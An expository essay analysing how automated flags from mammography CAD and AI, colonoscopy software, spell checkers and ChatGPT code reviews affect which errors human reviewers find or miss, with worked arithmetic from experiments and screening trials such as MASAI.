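People who rely too much on flags can still find more errors in total than they would without them. The students in Skitka's study caught more events overall with an automated monitor, even though they missed far more of the events it failed to announce. Flags raise the total if the extra flagged errors that reviewers catch outnumber the extra unflagged errors that they miss.

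### Gains on flagged errors and losses on unflagged ones

Let s be the flag coverage, F the share of flagged errors that reviewers find, and U the share of unflagged errors that they find. Reviewers who can see the flags find s × F + (1 − s) × U of all errors. The same sum, with the rates for reviewers who can't see the flags, gives the unaided total. Subtracting the unaided total from the aided one gives the balance:

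change in share found = s × (F aided − F unaided) − (1 − s) × (U unaided − U aided)

The letter-search experiment by Moher and colleagues supplies all the numbers. In the 75% condition, people found 89% of the circled targets and 42% of the others, compared with 63% for people who saw no circles. For every 100 targets, that means:

- Gain on circled targets: 0.75 × (89 − 63) = 19.5
- Loss on the other targets: 0.25 × (63 − 42) = 5.25

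The circles helped people find about 14 more targets per 100. False alarms did not differ significantly between the groups, so people weren't simply reporting a target more often.

This count treats all errors as equally serious. If they aren't, the flags do net harm only when an unflagged error is on average more than about 3.7 times as serious as a flagged one (19.5 divided by 5.25). That ratio is rough, since it would be 4.9 if the true loss on uncircled targets were 16 points instead of 21, and 3.0 if it were 26. Every uncircled target in the experiment also had a circle elsewhere on the display, so the ratio applies to misplaced flags and could differ for cases with no flags.

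A few serious errors are enough to reach a ratio of 3.7. Suppose that every fault the checker flags in the database plan takes an hour to repair, as do 95% of the faults it leaves unflagged. The remaining 5% destroy customer records and take 100 hours each to repair. The average unflagged fault then takes about six hours to repair, six times as long as a flagged one, so flags with the same gains and losses as Moher's circles would do more harm than good.

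### Why there is no fixed break-even coverage

According to the formula, gains and losses cancel out at a certain level of coverage. With a gain of 26 points and a loss of 21, that level is 21 / (26 + 21), or about 45%. A buyer could be wrong to conclude from this that any checker with lower coverage makes its users find fewer errors.

Detection rates measured with one set of flags can't be assumed to hold for less accurate flags. In Moher's 25% condition, where the circles were usually wrong, people relied on them less than the 75% group did. If they had found circled and uncircled targets at the same rates as that group, they would have found 54% of all targets, 9 points fewer than the 63% found by people without circles. They actually found 67%. That isn't significantly better than 63%, so the poorer circles may not have helped, but there is no sign of the predicted harm.

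The two groups' detection rates can be applied to either level of coverage:

| | Rates of the 25% group | Rates of the 75% group |
|---|---|---|
| Circles on 25% of targets | 67% (observed) | 54% |
| Circles on 75% of targets | 79% | 78% (observed) |

The bottom row suggests that the 75% group's heavier reliance on the circles did not help it find more targets. People who had the better circles but searched like the 25% group would have found about as many, though they would have taken longer. Moher and colleagues make a similar point, that searching the rest of the display more thoroughly would have had little downside for this group except the extra time.

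People made this adjustment with only a rough idea of how accurate the circles were. When asked how often a circle was on a target, counting displays with no target, the 75% group said 32% (the correct answer was 37.5%) and the 25% group said 23% (the correct answer was 12.5%).

Flags that mark more of the errors leave fewer unflagged, but reviewers are more likely to miss each one that remains. In the 25% condition, where circles marked 25 of every 100 targets, people missed about 28 of the other 75. In the 75% condition, they missed about 14 of the 25 uncircled targets. The miss rate for uncircled targets rose from 38% to 58%, but the number missed halved.

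A small improvement in coverage could instead lower the total number of faults found. Suppose that engineers find 90% of the faults that a checker flags and 50% of those it doesn't. At 80% coverage, they find 82% of all faults. If coverage rises to 85% and they search as before, they find 84%. But if the better checker makes them less careful and they find fewer than about 37% of the unflagged faults, the total drops below 82%. Moher's experiment tested only two levels of coverage, so it can't show how steeply detection of unflagged faults falls between them.

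People who ignored everything without a flag would still find s × F of the errors. With Moher's figures of 89% for circled targets and 63% for unaided search, they would find more errors than unaided search at any coverage above 71%. Above that level, over-reliance can't reduce the total found below that of unaided search, although it can change which errors people miss.

All this assumes that reviewers can tell how good the flags are. Moher's participants had practised with feedback, but in a screening clinic both cancers and the software's misses are rare. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) warn that readers might become less attentive as a tool improves, but add that they may see too few of its misses to notice the improvement. Readers might also not notice if the tool got worse, and would then keep relying on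 it as if it were still good, as in the 54% cell of the table.

### Errors that people would catch anyway

In a 2004 mammography study, readers were used to software that marked most cancers, but it marked only a third of the cancers in the new set of mammograms. These readers called back fewer of the patients with cancer than a group that worked without the software.

The marks also had little chance to help. Alberdi and colleagues found that readers without CAD called back 90% of the patients whose cancers the software had marked, so perfect use of the marks could have added only 10 points on a third of the cancers, or 3.3 detections per 100 cancers. The losses on the other cancers came to about 12 per 100, though some of that loss probably reflects differences between the two groups of readers. The smaller estimates given earlier, which exclude the six doubtful cases, were losses of 12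 points on cancers with no marks and 3 points on those with misplaced marks. Together they amount to 3.6 detections per 100 cancers. The largest possible gain in that smaller set is 4.2 per 100, so readers would have needed to use the correct marks almost perfectly to break even.

Marks on the other cancers could have helped far more. Readers without CAD called back only 46% of the patients whose X-rays had no marks at all, leaving room for a gain of 54 percentage points instead of 10. Not all of that gain was achievable, because four of the nine cancers were probably invisible.

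In the earlier British trial, CAD had marked 45 of the 60 cancers, the same coverage as in Moher's 75% condition. But readers caught 86% of the marked cancers without help, whereas Moher's participants found only 63% of their targets. The formula gives a gain of 1.2 cancers per 100 and a loss of 0.6, neither distinguishable from zero. The readers had less to gain than Moher's participants, and they ignored much of the available help.

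The gain may also depend on the reader's skill. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, 13 readers who found 63% of breast masses unaided found 68% with CAD, while seven readers who found 74% unaided found 73% with it. CAD could have helped the better readers less because it mostly marked masses they already saw. But scores within each group varied by far more than these changes, so chance could also explain the difference.

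Software can find cancers that people miss. Ciatto and colleagues tested CAD on 31 cancers from women whom screening had cleared. A review found that the original readers had plainly missed 11 of these cancers, and CAD marked 10 of the 11. The other 20 had shown only minimal signs and were barely visible, and CAD marked five of them.

### The human-machine diversity model

Strigini and colleagues approached this overlap as engineers approach a system with a backup. A backup is most useful if it fails on different occasions from the main component, a property called diversity. In the simplest version of their model, the tool draws attention to signs that the reader has overlooked and has no other influence. The reader then overlooks a cancer only if both of them miss it:

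P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the tool's misses are unrelated to the reader's, positive if both tend to miss the same cancers, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The British trial gives a rough estimate of the covariance if we count every failure to call a patient back as a miss. CAD missed 25% of the cancers and unaided readers missed 24.7%. If these misses were independent, both would have missed about 6% of the cancers, but both missed 14%.

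Moher and colleagues placed the circles at random, regardless of how hard each target was to see. They acknowledge that real software may fail more often on the images that people also find difficult, which would make its flags less useful than the circles in the experiment.

Strigini and colleagues doubted that the simple version fits real readers, since a tool can also change how people search and judge. Their fuller model works for each class of cancers separately and allows for any such influence:

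P(reader fails) = P(reader fails when tool is right) + P(tool fails) × t

Here t is how much more often the reader fails when the tool fails than when it is right. The overall failure rate is the average across classes, weighted by how common each class is. They illustrate this with invented but realistic numbers:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the clinic | 90% | 10% |
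| Tool fails | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails when tool is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader fails when tool fails | 18% | 90% |
| t | 4 points | 50 points |

Readers miss 14.3% of the easy cancers and 60.5% of the difficult ones, or 18.9% overall. If designers cut the tool's failure rate on easy cancers to a tenth of its current level, the readers' overall miss rate would fall only to 18.7%, even though easy cancers are nine times as common as difficult ones. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%. Even a perfect tool would leave it at 16.6%, because readers sometimes dismiss cancers that the tool has correctly marked.

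An estimate based only on the tool's average failure rate and the average t would be that readers miss 17.5% of cancers. This is 1.4 points too low because the tool fails most often where its failures matter most. The miss rate also depends on the mix of cases. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, the same readers with the same tool would miss 23.5%.

The value of t can be large even if the tool's failures mislead no one. If some cancers in a class are easy for both the reader and the tool, and others are hard for both, their failures will coincide even if the reader ignores the tool. We also can't tell from t whether the tool helps, because both of the rates in t come from readers who have the tool. The balance formula measures whether it helps by comparing these readers with unaided ones.

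Designers can use the model to decide which errors to target. Alberdi and colleagues argue in their handbook chapter that tuning a tool to catch the errors its users tend to miss may help more than raising its average accuracy. For example, suppose half the faults in the database plan are easy and half are hard, and engineers working unaided find 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. They find 95% of the faults the checker flags, whether easy or hard, and the flags do not affect how well they find the rest. A checker that flags every easy fault and 60% of the hard ones has 80% coverage, and engineers using it find 84% of all faults. A checker that flags 40% of the easy faults and 90% of the hard ones has 65% coverage, but engineers using it find 91%.

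Designers can make a tool catch more hard faults by lowering its flagging threshold, but it will also produce more false flags.

### Time spent on false flags

False flags take time to check, which may leave reviewers less time to search for unflagged errors. The handbook chapter gives this as one reason too many false flags might lead readers to miss more cancers. This could happen even if the readers' trust in the software stayed the same.

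Suppose the engineer has an hour to review the 40-step plan. As before, reading an ordinary step takes two minutes and reveals half of the faults, while investigating a flag takes five minutes and reveals 90%. The engineer checks the flags first, then reads as many of the other steps as time allows.

| | No checker | Flags 10% of sound steps | Flags 20% of sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per plan | 0 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
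| Minutes spent on flags | 0 | 27 | 46 |
| Unflagged steps read | 30 of 40 | 16.5 of 34.6 | 7 of 30.8 |
| Unflagged faults found | 37.5% | 24% | 11% |
| All faults found | 37.5% | 77% | 74% |

Doubling the rate of false flags halves the engineer's chance of finding an unflagged fault but barely changes the total number of faults found. In the middle column, the engineer takes an average of 19 minutes to find a fault by checking flags and nearly six hours by checking unflagged steps. The engineer should therefore check the flags first unless an unflagged fault is about 18 times as serious as a flagged one.

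A checker helps less if it mostly flags faults the engineer would have found anyway, because the engineer then spends time on false flags and finds few additional faults. It helps more if correct flags save time. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, average reading time fell when readers used CAD, in one comparison from 127 to 104 minutes per set of images. The saved time helps reviewers find unflagged errors only if they spend it looking for them, and Moher's 75% group used it to finish sooner.

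## Results from screening clinics

Researchers who run reader experiments know in advance which X-rays show cancer, but a screening clinic doesn't. It does further tests only on the women its readers call back, and everyone else gets a clear result. If the readers miss a cancer, the clinic usually finds out only when the woman notices a lump or comes for her next screening.

### Interval cancers as a measure of misses

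Interval cancers, which are found between a clear result and the next screening, are typically more aggressive than other cancers. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, their frequency is a central measure of how well screening works.

Counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, is a hard way to measure the harm that flags do, partly because these cancers are rare. RSNA's *AI identifies interval breast cancer* describes a group of 134,217 British women, of whom 524, or about 4 in 1,000, developed an interval cancer. Many interval cancers were also invisible at the time of screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked back at the earlier images of 46 women, knowing where each cancer had appeared. They judged that the original readers had plainly missed eight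 of the cancers and that ten more had shown small but significant signs. The other 28 had shown nothing specific or nothing at all.

An AI system marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases and a wrong place in 11. Combining these figures suggests that about one woman in 1,000 has an interval cancer that was visible at screening but that AI would not mark correctly. The true number is probably lower, since AI should do better on the visible cancers. If flags made readers miss a fifth more of these cancers, a clinic that screens 10,000 women would have two more interval cancers on top of the usual 39 or so, and its staff could not tell which two were the extra ones.

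Some missed cancers grow slowly and are found at the next screening, so they never become interval cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's AI on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, longer than the three years between British screenings. Over that period, the first human reader's sensitivity was only 44%.

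### CAD in American and British clinics

American clinics adopted the older CAD software quickly. By 2008 they were using it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. A year earlier, Joshua Fenton and colleagues had published an unfavorable study of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which started using CAD during the study. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study questions accuracy of breast CAD* (2007) reports that CAD increased callbacks by 32% and biopsies by 20%, but had no clear effect on the early detection of invasive cancers. Fenton's group estimated that clinics called back 156 healthy women for each additional woman diagnosed because of CAD.

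*Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues, 2008) describes the main objections. Radiologists had used CAD for only 7% of the mammograms, or about 30,000, and they may need weeks or years to get used to it. The first objection matters even more for cancers that CAD did not mark. At the study's average rate, those 30,000 mammograms would include about 165 cancers. In the British reader trial, CAD left 5% to 10% of cancers unmarked. If the same was true here, and readers' detection rate for those cancers fell by the 11 percentage points estimated earlier, they would have missed one or two more cancers.

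A second study by Fenton and colleagues (2011) again found that radiologists using CAD called back more healthy women without catching a larger share of cancers. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* notes that the invasive cancers they found were no smaller or less advanced than those found without CAD. Lehman and colleagues (2015) also found no improvement in accuracy, this time with digital mammograms.

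Matthew Gromet's 2008 study of 231,221 mammograms favoured CAD. Of these, 112,413 were each read by two people and 118,808 by one person using CAD, about four times as many CAD readings as in Fenton's first study. Muralidhar and colleagues, who support CAD, call Gromet's study a strong rebuttal. They report that CAD increased a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in the number of women called back.

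Gromet was partly asking whether CAD could replace a second reader. This question matters most in Europe, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the research on it. The British CADET II trial (2008), also led by Gilbert, found that one reader with CAD detected about as many cancers as two readers without it, but called back slightly more women.

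A result like this can't show whether the marks make a reader's search worse. Suppose one reader finds 75 of 100 cancers and a second reader raises the total to 82. If CAD helps the first reader find nine more marked cancers but causes them to miss two unmarked ones, the total is also 82. Those two misses would show up only in a comparison with one reader working without CAD.

### The MASAI trial

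The best evidence on current AI comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious regions, but only in examinations that scored 8 or more.

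Radiologists could see the score from the start, while the marks stayed hidden until they had finished reading the images. The score was therefore a concurrent display and the marks were a second-reader display. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, give the results at screening, and Lund University gives the interval cancers after two years:

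| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Reviewers in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and almost no increase in false alarms. These results are far better than those for CAD in Fenton's studies.

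The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The AI group had 12% fewer, but Allegretto reports a p-value of 0.41 in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

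Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. The trial assigned women at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, but the known totals are 420 with AI and 355 without. Chance may explain some of this gap. The rest probably consists of cancers in the group without AI that nobody has found yet, and cancers in the AI group that would never have caused symptoms. The interval cancers from those two years therefore probably don't include every cancer that readers missed.

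In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain that they wanted the scores to influence readers. They expected low scores to make readers less likely to call back healthy women, and high scores to make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. They deliberately tried to shift the criterion, as CAD seems to have done by accident when it marked nothing.

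The paper argues that AI did not seem to bias readers harmfully, because false alarms did not increase. That is good evidence that readers did not accept too many false flags. Readers also called back only 39% of the women whose scores were in the top 1%, although their instructions were to call back all of them except obvious false positives. But over-reliance on low scores would lead readers to miss cancers without raising more false alarms, so the false-alarm result is little evidence against it.

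### Cancers that the AI rated low risk

Lång and colleagues break down the results by score for the AI group's first 40,000 women:

| AI score | Marks available | Examinations | Women called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 2,875 | 416 | 208 |
| 8–9 | Yes | 6,351 | 181 | 30 |
| 1–7 | No | 30,464 | 259 | 6 |

(The AI failed to score another 306 examinations.)

Readers evidently didn't treat a low score as final, since they called back 259 women with low scores, some because of symptoms they had reported. But readers found only one cancer for every 5,000 low-scoring examinations. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading for each cancer.

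The table doesn't show how many cancers readers missed in this group, but screening without AI provides a rough comparison. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied a different AI system to past examinations from Norway, which readers had assessed without AI. The 70% with the lowest scores contained 1.8% of the cancers that screening had found. In MASAI, examinations scored 1 to 7 made up 76% of the total and contained 2.5% of the cancers found. If low scores had caused the Swedish readers to miss many cancers, their share should have been smaller than the Norwegian one. However, the Swedish share is based on six cancers, which are too few to rule out a substantial loss, and the two AI systems may rank cancers differently.

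Even a large loss would not cancel out the gains in the MASAI trial. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers' median sensitivity fell by nearly half on cancers that the AI missed. If low scores had the same effect in MASAI, readers without AI would have found about 11 of these cancers instead of six. The AI group would have missed about five cancers because of the low scores, but it found 41 more cancers overall than the other group at that stage of the trial.

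Lång told Allegretto that her team is now running the same AI on the control group's examinations. This will show how often readers without AI find the cancers that the AI rates low risk, a baseline that most clinical studies lack. The comparison will be imperfect because two people read each control examination and only one read each low-scoring examination in the AI group. It will also involve few cancers, since at the rate in the table, readers would have found about eight low-scoring cancers in the whole AI group.

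Readers in the AI group found more of most kinds of invasive cancer but fewer lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. If the AI tended to give lobular cancers low scores, it might have falsely reassured readers. But the difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that did not find lower scores for lobular cancers.

Radiologists can find some cancers that AI rates low risk. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* includes 24 cancers found in Norwegian screening even though an AI scored the examinations 1 to 7. On review, radiologists considered only five clearly visible. This suggests that most cancers in low-scoring examinations are also hard for people to see, so over-reliance on the AI would cause fewer additional misses than if they were easy to spot.

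### Why sorting says little about marks

MASAI's overall result combines the effects of the scores, the marks and the second reader for high-risk cases. The AI could have improved detection by directing radiologists' effort to women more likely to have cancer, even if its marks made radiologists worse at searching the rest of each image. The breakdown by score doesn't show whether the marks had this effect, because it doesn't separate cancers that the AI marked correctly from cancers in images where it marked only something else.

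Misplaced marks may be common among the cancers that readers miss. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 interval cancers in women with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI gave eight of the examinations a low score. It marked the cancer in three of the other ten and a different part of the breast in seven. The scars and clips may have made the AI less accurate than usual.

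The German PRAIM study is larger than MASAI but has similar limits. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, compared two readers with AI support to two without it. The AI classified examinations as normal or suspicious only when its confidence was high, and made no prediction about the rest. If a radiologist judged an examination to be normal that the AI had classified as suspicious, a "safety net" showed the region in question. PRAIM therefore used AI mainly to sort cases, with marks as a second check.

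The study covered 463,094 women, 260,739 of them with AI support. Readers with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 found without it (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), according to the abstract published by the Institut national du cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI-supported mammography is safe and effective in real-world settings* reports that readers with AI also called back slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

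Radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of examinations may have differed in other ways. CancerNetwork's *AI-supported mammography screening leads to increased breast cancer detection rate* reports that data on interval cancers will have to come from later research. Until then, nobody can tell whether the "normal" label led radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise have caught.

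The benefit may also depend on how many people read each mammogram. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes an American study that compared examinations from 2024 and 2025, when radiologists had AI, with those from the previous two years. Only one person reads each mammogram there, so AI could not help by selecting which ones needed a second reader.

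### Colonoscopy and loss of skill

AI in colonoscopy marks regions but does no sorting. The software draws boxes around possible polyps on the live video as the doctor moves a camera through the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without the boxes after they had become used to them. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of these unaided examinations than before the software arrived. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop.

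This suggests a loss of skill, which is a different problem from relying too much on the boxes and missing an unboxed polyp while the software is on. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a doctor on their first day with the software can rely on it too much even though their skills are intact.

A clinic would need three measurements to separate lost skill from the effect of having boxes on the screen. Suppose that before the clinic installs the software, its doctors find 70% of the polyps that the software would leave unboxed. A year later, they find 64% of such polyps with the software off and 60% with it on. The six-point drop is lost skill, and the further four-point drop is the effect of the boxes. A clinic that measured its unaided baseline only after a year would detect only the four-point drop.

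## Reviewing prose and code with automated marks

In prose and code, a flag usually comes with a suggested correction or an explanation, whereas a box on an X-ray or a colonoscopy video shows only where to look. Reviewers can check the explanation, and it may remind them to look for the same kind of error elsewhere. Flags might therefore interfere less with the search for unflagged errors in prose and code than in images. But a page of written comments can also look like a finished review, so reviewers might stop looking too soon.

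### A spelling and grammar checker

Galletta, Everard and colleagues (2003), in *Cognitive fit and an intelligent agent for a word processor*, gave 33 undergraduates a passage with 15 planted items: five errors that Microsoft Word flagged, five that it missed, and five false flags on correct wording. The group's fuller 2005 account covers 65 students (33 undergraduates, possibly the same ones, and 32 graduate students), who used Word 2003 to edit a business letter containing the same mix of items. One of the unflagged errors was "role-out" for "roll-out".

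The checker was on for 37 students and off for 28. Everyone edited the same letter, so the second group provides an unaided baseline for each kind of item. The researchers also split the students at the median verbal score on university admission tests.

With the checker on, students in both the stronger and weaker halves by verbal ability left fewer flagged errors in the letter, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones. Both groups did worse on the false flags, and higher verbal ability did not prevent this. On errors the checker didn't flag, the stronger students did much better than the weaker ones without the checker but no better with it. Stronger students who used the checker left about twice as many of these errors uncorrected as stronger students who didn't.

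The best readers in the British mammography trial may also have lost the most from CAD. Part of the reason in both cases could be that people who find few unflagged errors unaided have fewer to lose. Twice as many misses is also a smaller loss than it sounds, because the letter had only five unflagged errors, so the extra misses can't have averaged more than about two and a half per student.

The checker flagged half of the real errors in the test, so a one-point loss on unflagged errors cancels a one-point gain on flagged ones. The stronger students had little trouble with the flagged errors anyway, so the checker probably lowered the total number of errors they corrected. It probably raised the total for the weaker students. In ordinary use, it may have flagged fewer than half of grammar errors. Kies found that Word 2003 caught only six of the 20 most common ones.

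The San Mateo Daily Journal gave more dramatic figures for the 33-student experiment. It reported that students with higher verbal scores made an average of 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while those with lower scores made 12.3 without it and 17 with it. These totals are hard to accept because both figures with the software exceed the 15 planted items, and the abstract of the 2003 paper says that the checker generally improved performance.

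The researchers suggest that students had a false sense of security about unmarked text, or were glad not to have to check it. Error counts can't show whether the students skimmed that text or noticed odd words and let them pass.

### One comment and the bugs it did not mention

Programmers usually review each other's changes before adding them to a shared program, and each reviewer can see earlier comments. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether an existing comment narrows the next reviewer's search. The comment appeared to come from another person, not from software, but like a correct flag with an explanation, it identified a real error and explained it.

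In this online experiment, 85 developers each reviewed one of two changes to Java code. Each change contained three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half of the developers, chosen at random, saw a comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same kind, and the rest saw no comments. The researchers counted how many developers found the other two bugs.

In the first change, the matching bugs were failures to handle a missing value passed in from elsewhere in the program. Reviewers seldom look for these bugs because they assume the other code has already checked for missing values. In the second change, the matching bugs produced a wrong result for an unusual input, and reviewers normally look for bugs of this kind.

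| | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First change: same kind (missing value) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: other kind (wrong result) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change: same kind (wrong result) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: other kind (missing value) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook and don't distract them from other kinds. There is good support for the first claim, although 21 and 17 developers are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Developers who saw no comment and overlooked the missing-value bug often said that they don't usually check for such things. Marks on mammograms are less useful as reminders, because the reader already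 knows to look for cancer.

The evidence that comments do no harm is weaker. Across both changes, 27 of 43 developers with a comment found the bug of the other kind (63%), compared with 30 of 42 without (71%). The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 29 points worse to 11 points better, which includes both no effect and the 11-point loss estimated earlier for cancers that CAD left unmarked. Spadini and colleagues argue that a much larger study with the same detection rates would show only a trivial effect. But in the first change, detection was 82% without a comment and 67% with one, and a drop that large would matter to someone relying on the review.

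Their rules for excluding participants could also hide some harm. The rules left out developers who appeared to have skipped or skimmed the code, based on how long they took and whether they entered any remarks. A developer who read the comment, assumed the main problem was settled and stopped would look the same as one who never took the task seriously.

Even so, the comments increased the number of unflagged bugs that developers found. Those given a comment found 50 of a possible 86 (58%), and those without one found 40 of 84 (48%). Most of this gain comes from the missing-value bug in the first change, so the gain depends on the program containing a second error like the flagged one. If a checker correctly flags a step in the database plan that deletes records without a backup, the engineer may well look harder at the other deletions, but the flag won't help them find a faulty access permission.

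### Starting from ChatGPT's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave reviewers a list of comments. They recruited 29 developers with industrial experience and analysed 72 of their reviews. The programs were small, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, and the researchers had planted an average of four issues in each. Some were bugs, but most were problems that made the code harder to maintain, such as duplication.

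Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each in a different condition. In the manual condition, they wrote the review from scratch. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which ran on GPT-4 at the time. They could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told developers that software had generated it.

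| Average per review, unless stated | Manual | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues kept from it | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
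| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers accepted most of what ChatGPT listed, whereas the radiologists in Nishikawa's study ignored more than two-thirds of CAD's correct marks. Two differences may explain this: most CAD marks in screening are false, and CAD marks come with no explanation that a radiologist could check.

ChatGPT's review made the final reviews longer without helping developers find more of the planted issues. To see whether the additional issues mattered, the researchers asked two outside developers to rate severity from 1 (optional to fix) to 3 (serious enough to block the change). The planted issues averaged 2.2. Among the other issues, those that people found in manual reviews averaged 1.8 and those that ChatGPT found averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only modestly, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little. The planted issues were clearly more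 serious, and ChatGPT missed some of the worst, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

### Did the list make reviewers miss more?

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Tufano and colleagues infer that the developers who started from these reviews found hardly any more issues themselves because the reviews had biased their search, but the totals alone don't establish this.

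Suppose that developers kept all of ChatGPT's correct comments. They would then have got 42 of their 50 percentage points from ChatGPT and found only about 14% of the issues it had missed (8 out of 58). To know whether that is a loss, we need the rate at which manual reviewers found those same issues. Manual reviewers found 50% of all the planted issues, so their rate on the ones ChatGPT missed depends on how they did on the ones it listed:

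| Manual reviewers' rate on issues ChatGPT listed | Their rate on issues ChatGPT missed | Loss when starting from ChatGPT's review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 36 points |
| 80% | 28% | 14 points |
| 100% | 14% | None |

In the last row, ChatGPT's review made no difference, because people would have found everything it listed. In the first row, it helped a great deal with the listed issues but hurt the search for other issues just as much. The true effect is probably between these two, because issues that are easy for software to find are often easy for people too. The loss would be smaller in every row if developers rejected some of ChatGPT's correct comments. These figures are also rough because they combine a median with an average.

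The sample is too small for a precise estimate of even the overall effect. The odds of finding a planted issue were almost identical with and without ChatGPT's review, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about half the odds without the review to about double.

The complete review allows a more direct comparison because it flagged all four planted issues and nothing else. Manual reviewers found about two of the four, which means they reported between five and six other issues. Developers who started from the complete review also added between five and six. By this rough count, a correct and complete-looking list did not reduce how many other issues people reported. The count doesn't show whether the two groups found equally important issues, since nobody had established which of the others were real.

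Response times also differ from those in the attention experiments. In Moher's letter search, people whose circles were usually right gave up sooner. Developers who started from a list took longer on average than manual reviewers, though none of the differences in time is statistically significant. A red circle can be dismissed at a glance, but checking a comment takes longer because the reviewer has to read that part of the program.

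### When several reviewers see the same list

The lists most clearly affected which lines reviewers commented on. Individual reviewers commented on about as many lines in all three conditions, but manual reviewers chose different lines from one another, while those who started from a list mostly stayed with the lines it mentioned. For one program, Tufano and colleagues compared three manual reviews with three that began with ChatGPT's list. The manual reviews contained eight issues in places that only one of the three reviewers had mentioned, compared with three in the reviews that began with the list.

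This matters when more than one person reviews the same work. Suppose each of two reviewers finds half of the issues. If their misses are unrelated, together they find 75%. If both start with the same list of 42% of the issues and each independently finds 14% of the rest, each still finds half, but together they find only 57%. In practice, reviewers working without the list would find less than 75% together, since they tend to miss the same difficult issues. Strigini's model describes the same kind of overlap between a person and a tool. Here a shared tool increases the overlap between two people, and an experiment that scores each reviewer separately will not detect the increase.

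The comments don't show which lines the reviewers read. A developer may have read every line and relied on the list to decide which ones deserved a comment.

The experiment's 42% may also overstate how much such a tool covers in real projects. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as human reviewers on 240 proposed code changes, but it found only 10% of the issues the reviewers raised.

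### OpenAI's critic model

A few months before Tufano's experiment, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tried a similar arrangement with a model trained specifically to point out errors (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They wanted to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers for training, who often overlook mistakes in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes parts of an answer and comments on what is wrong with each.

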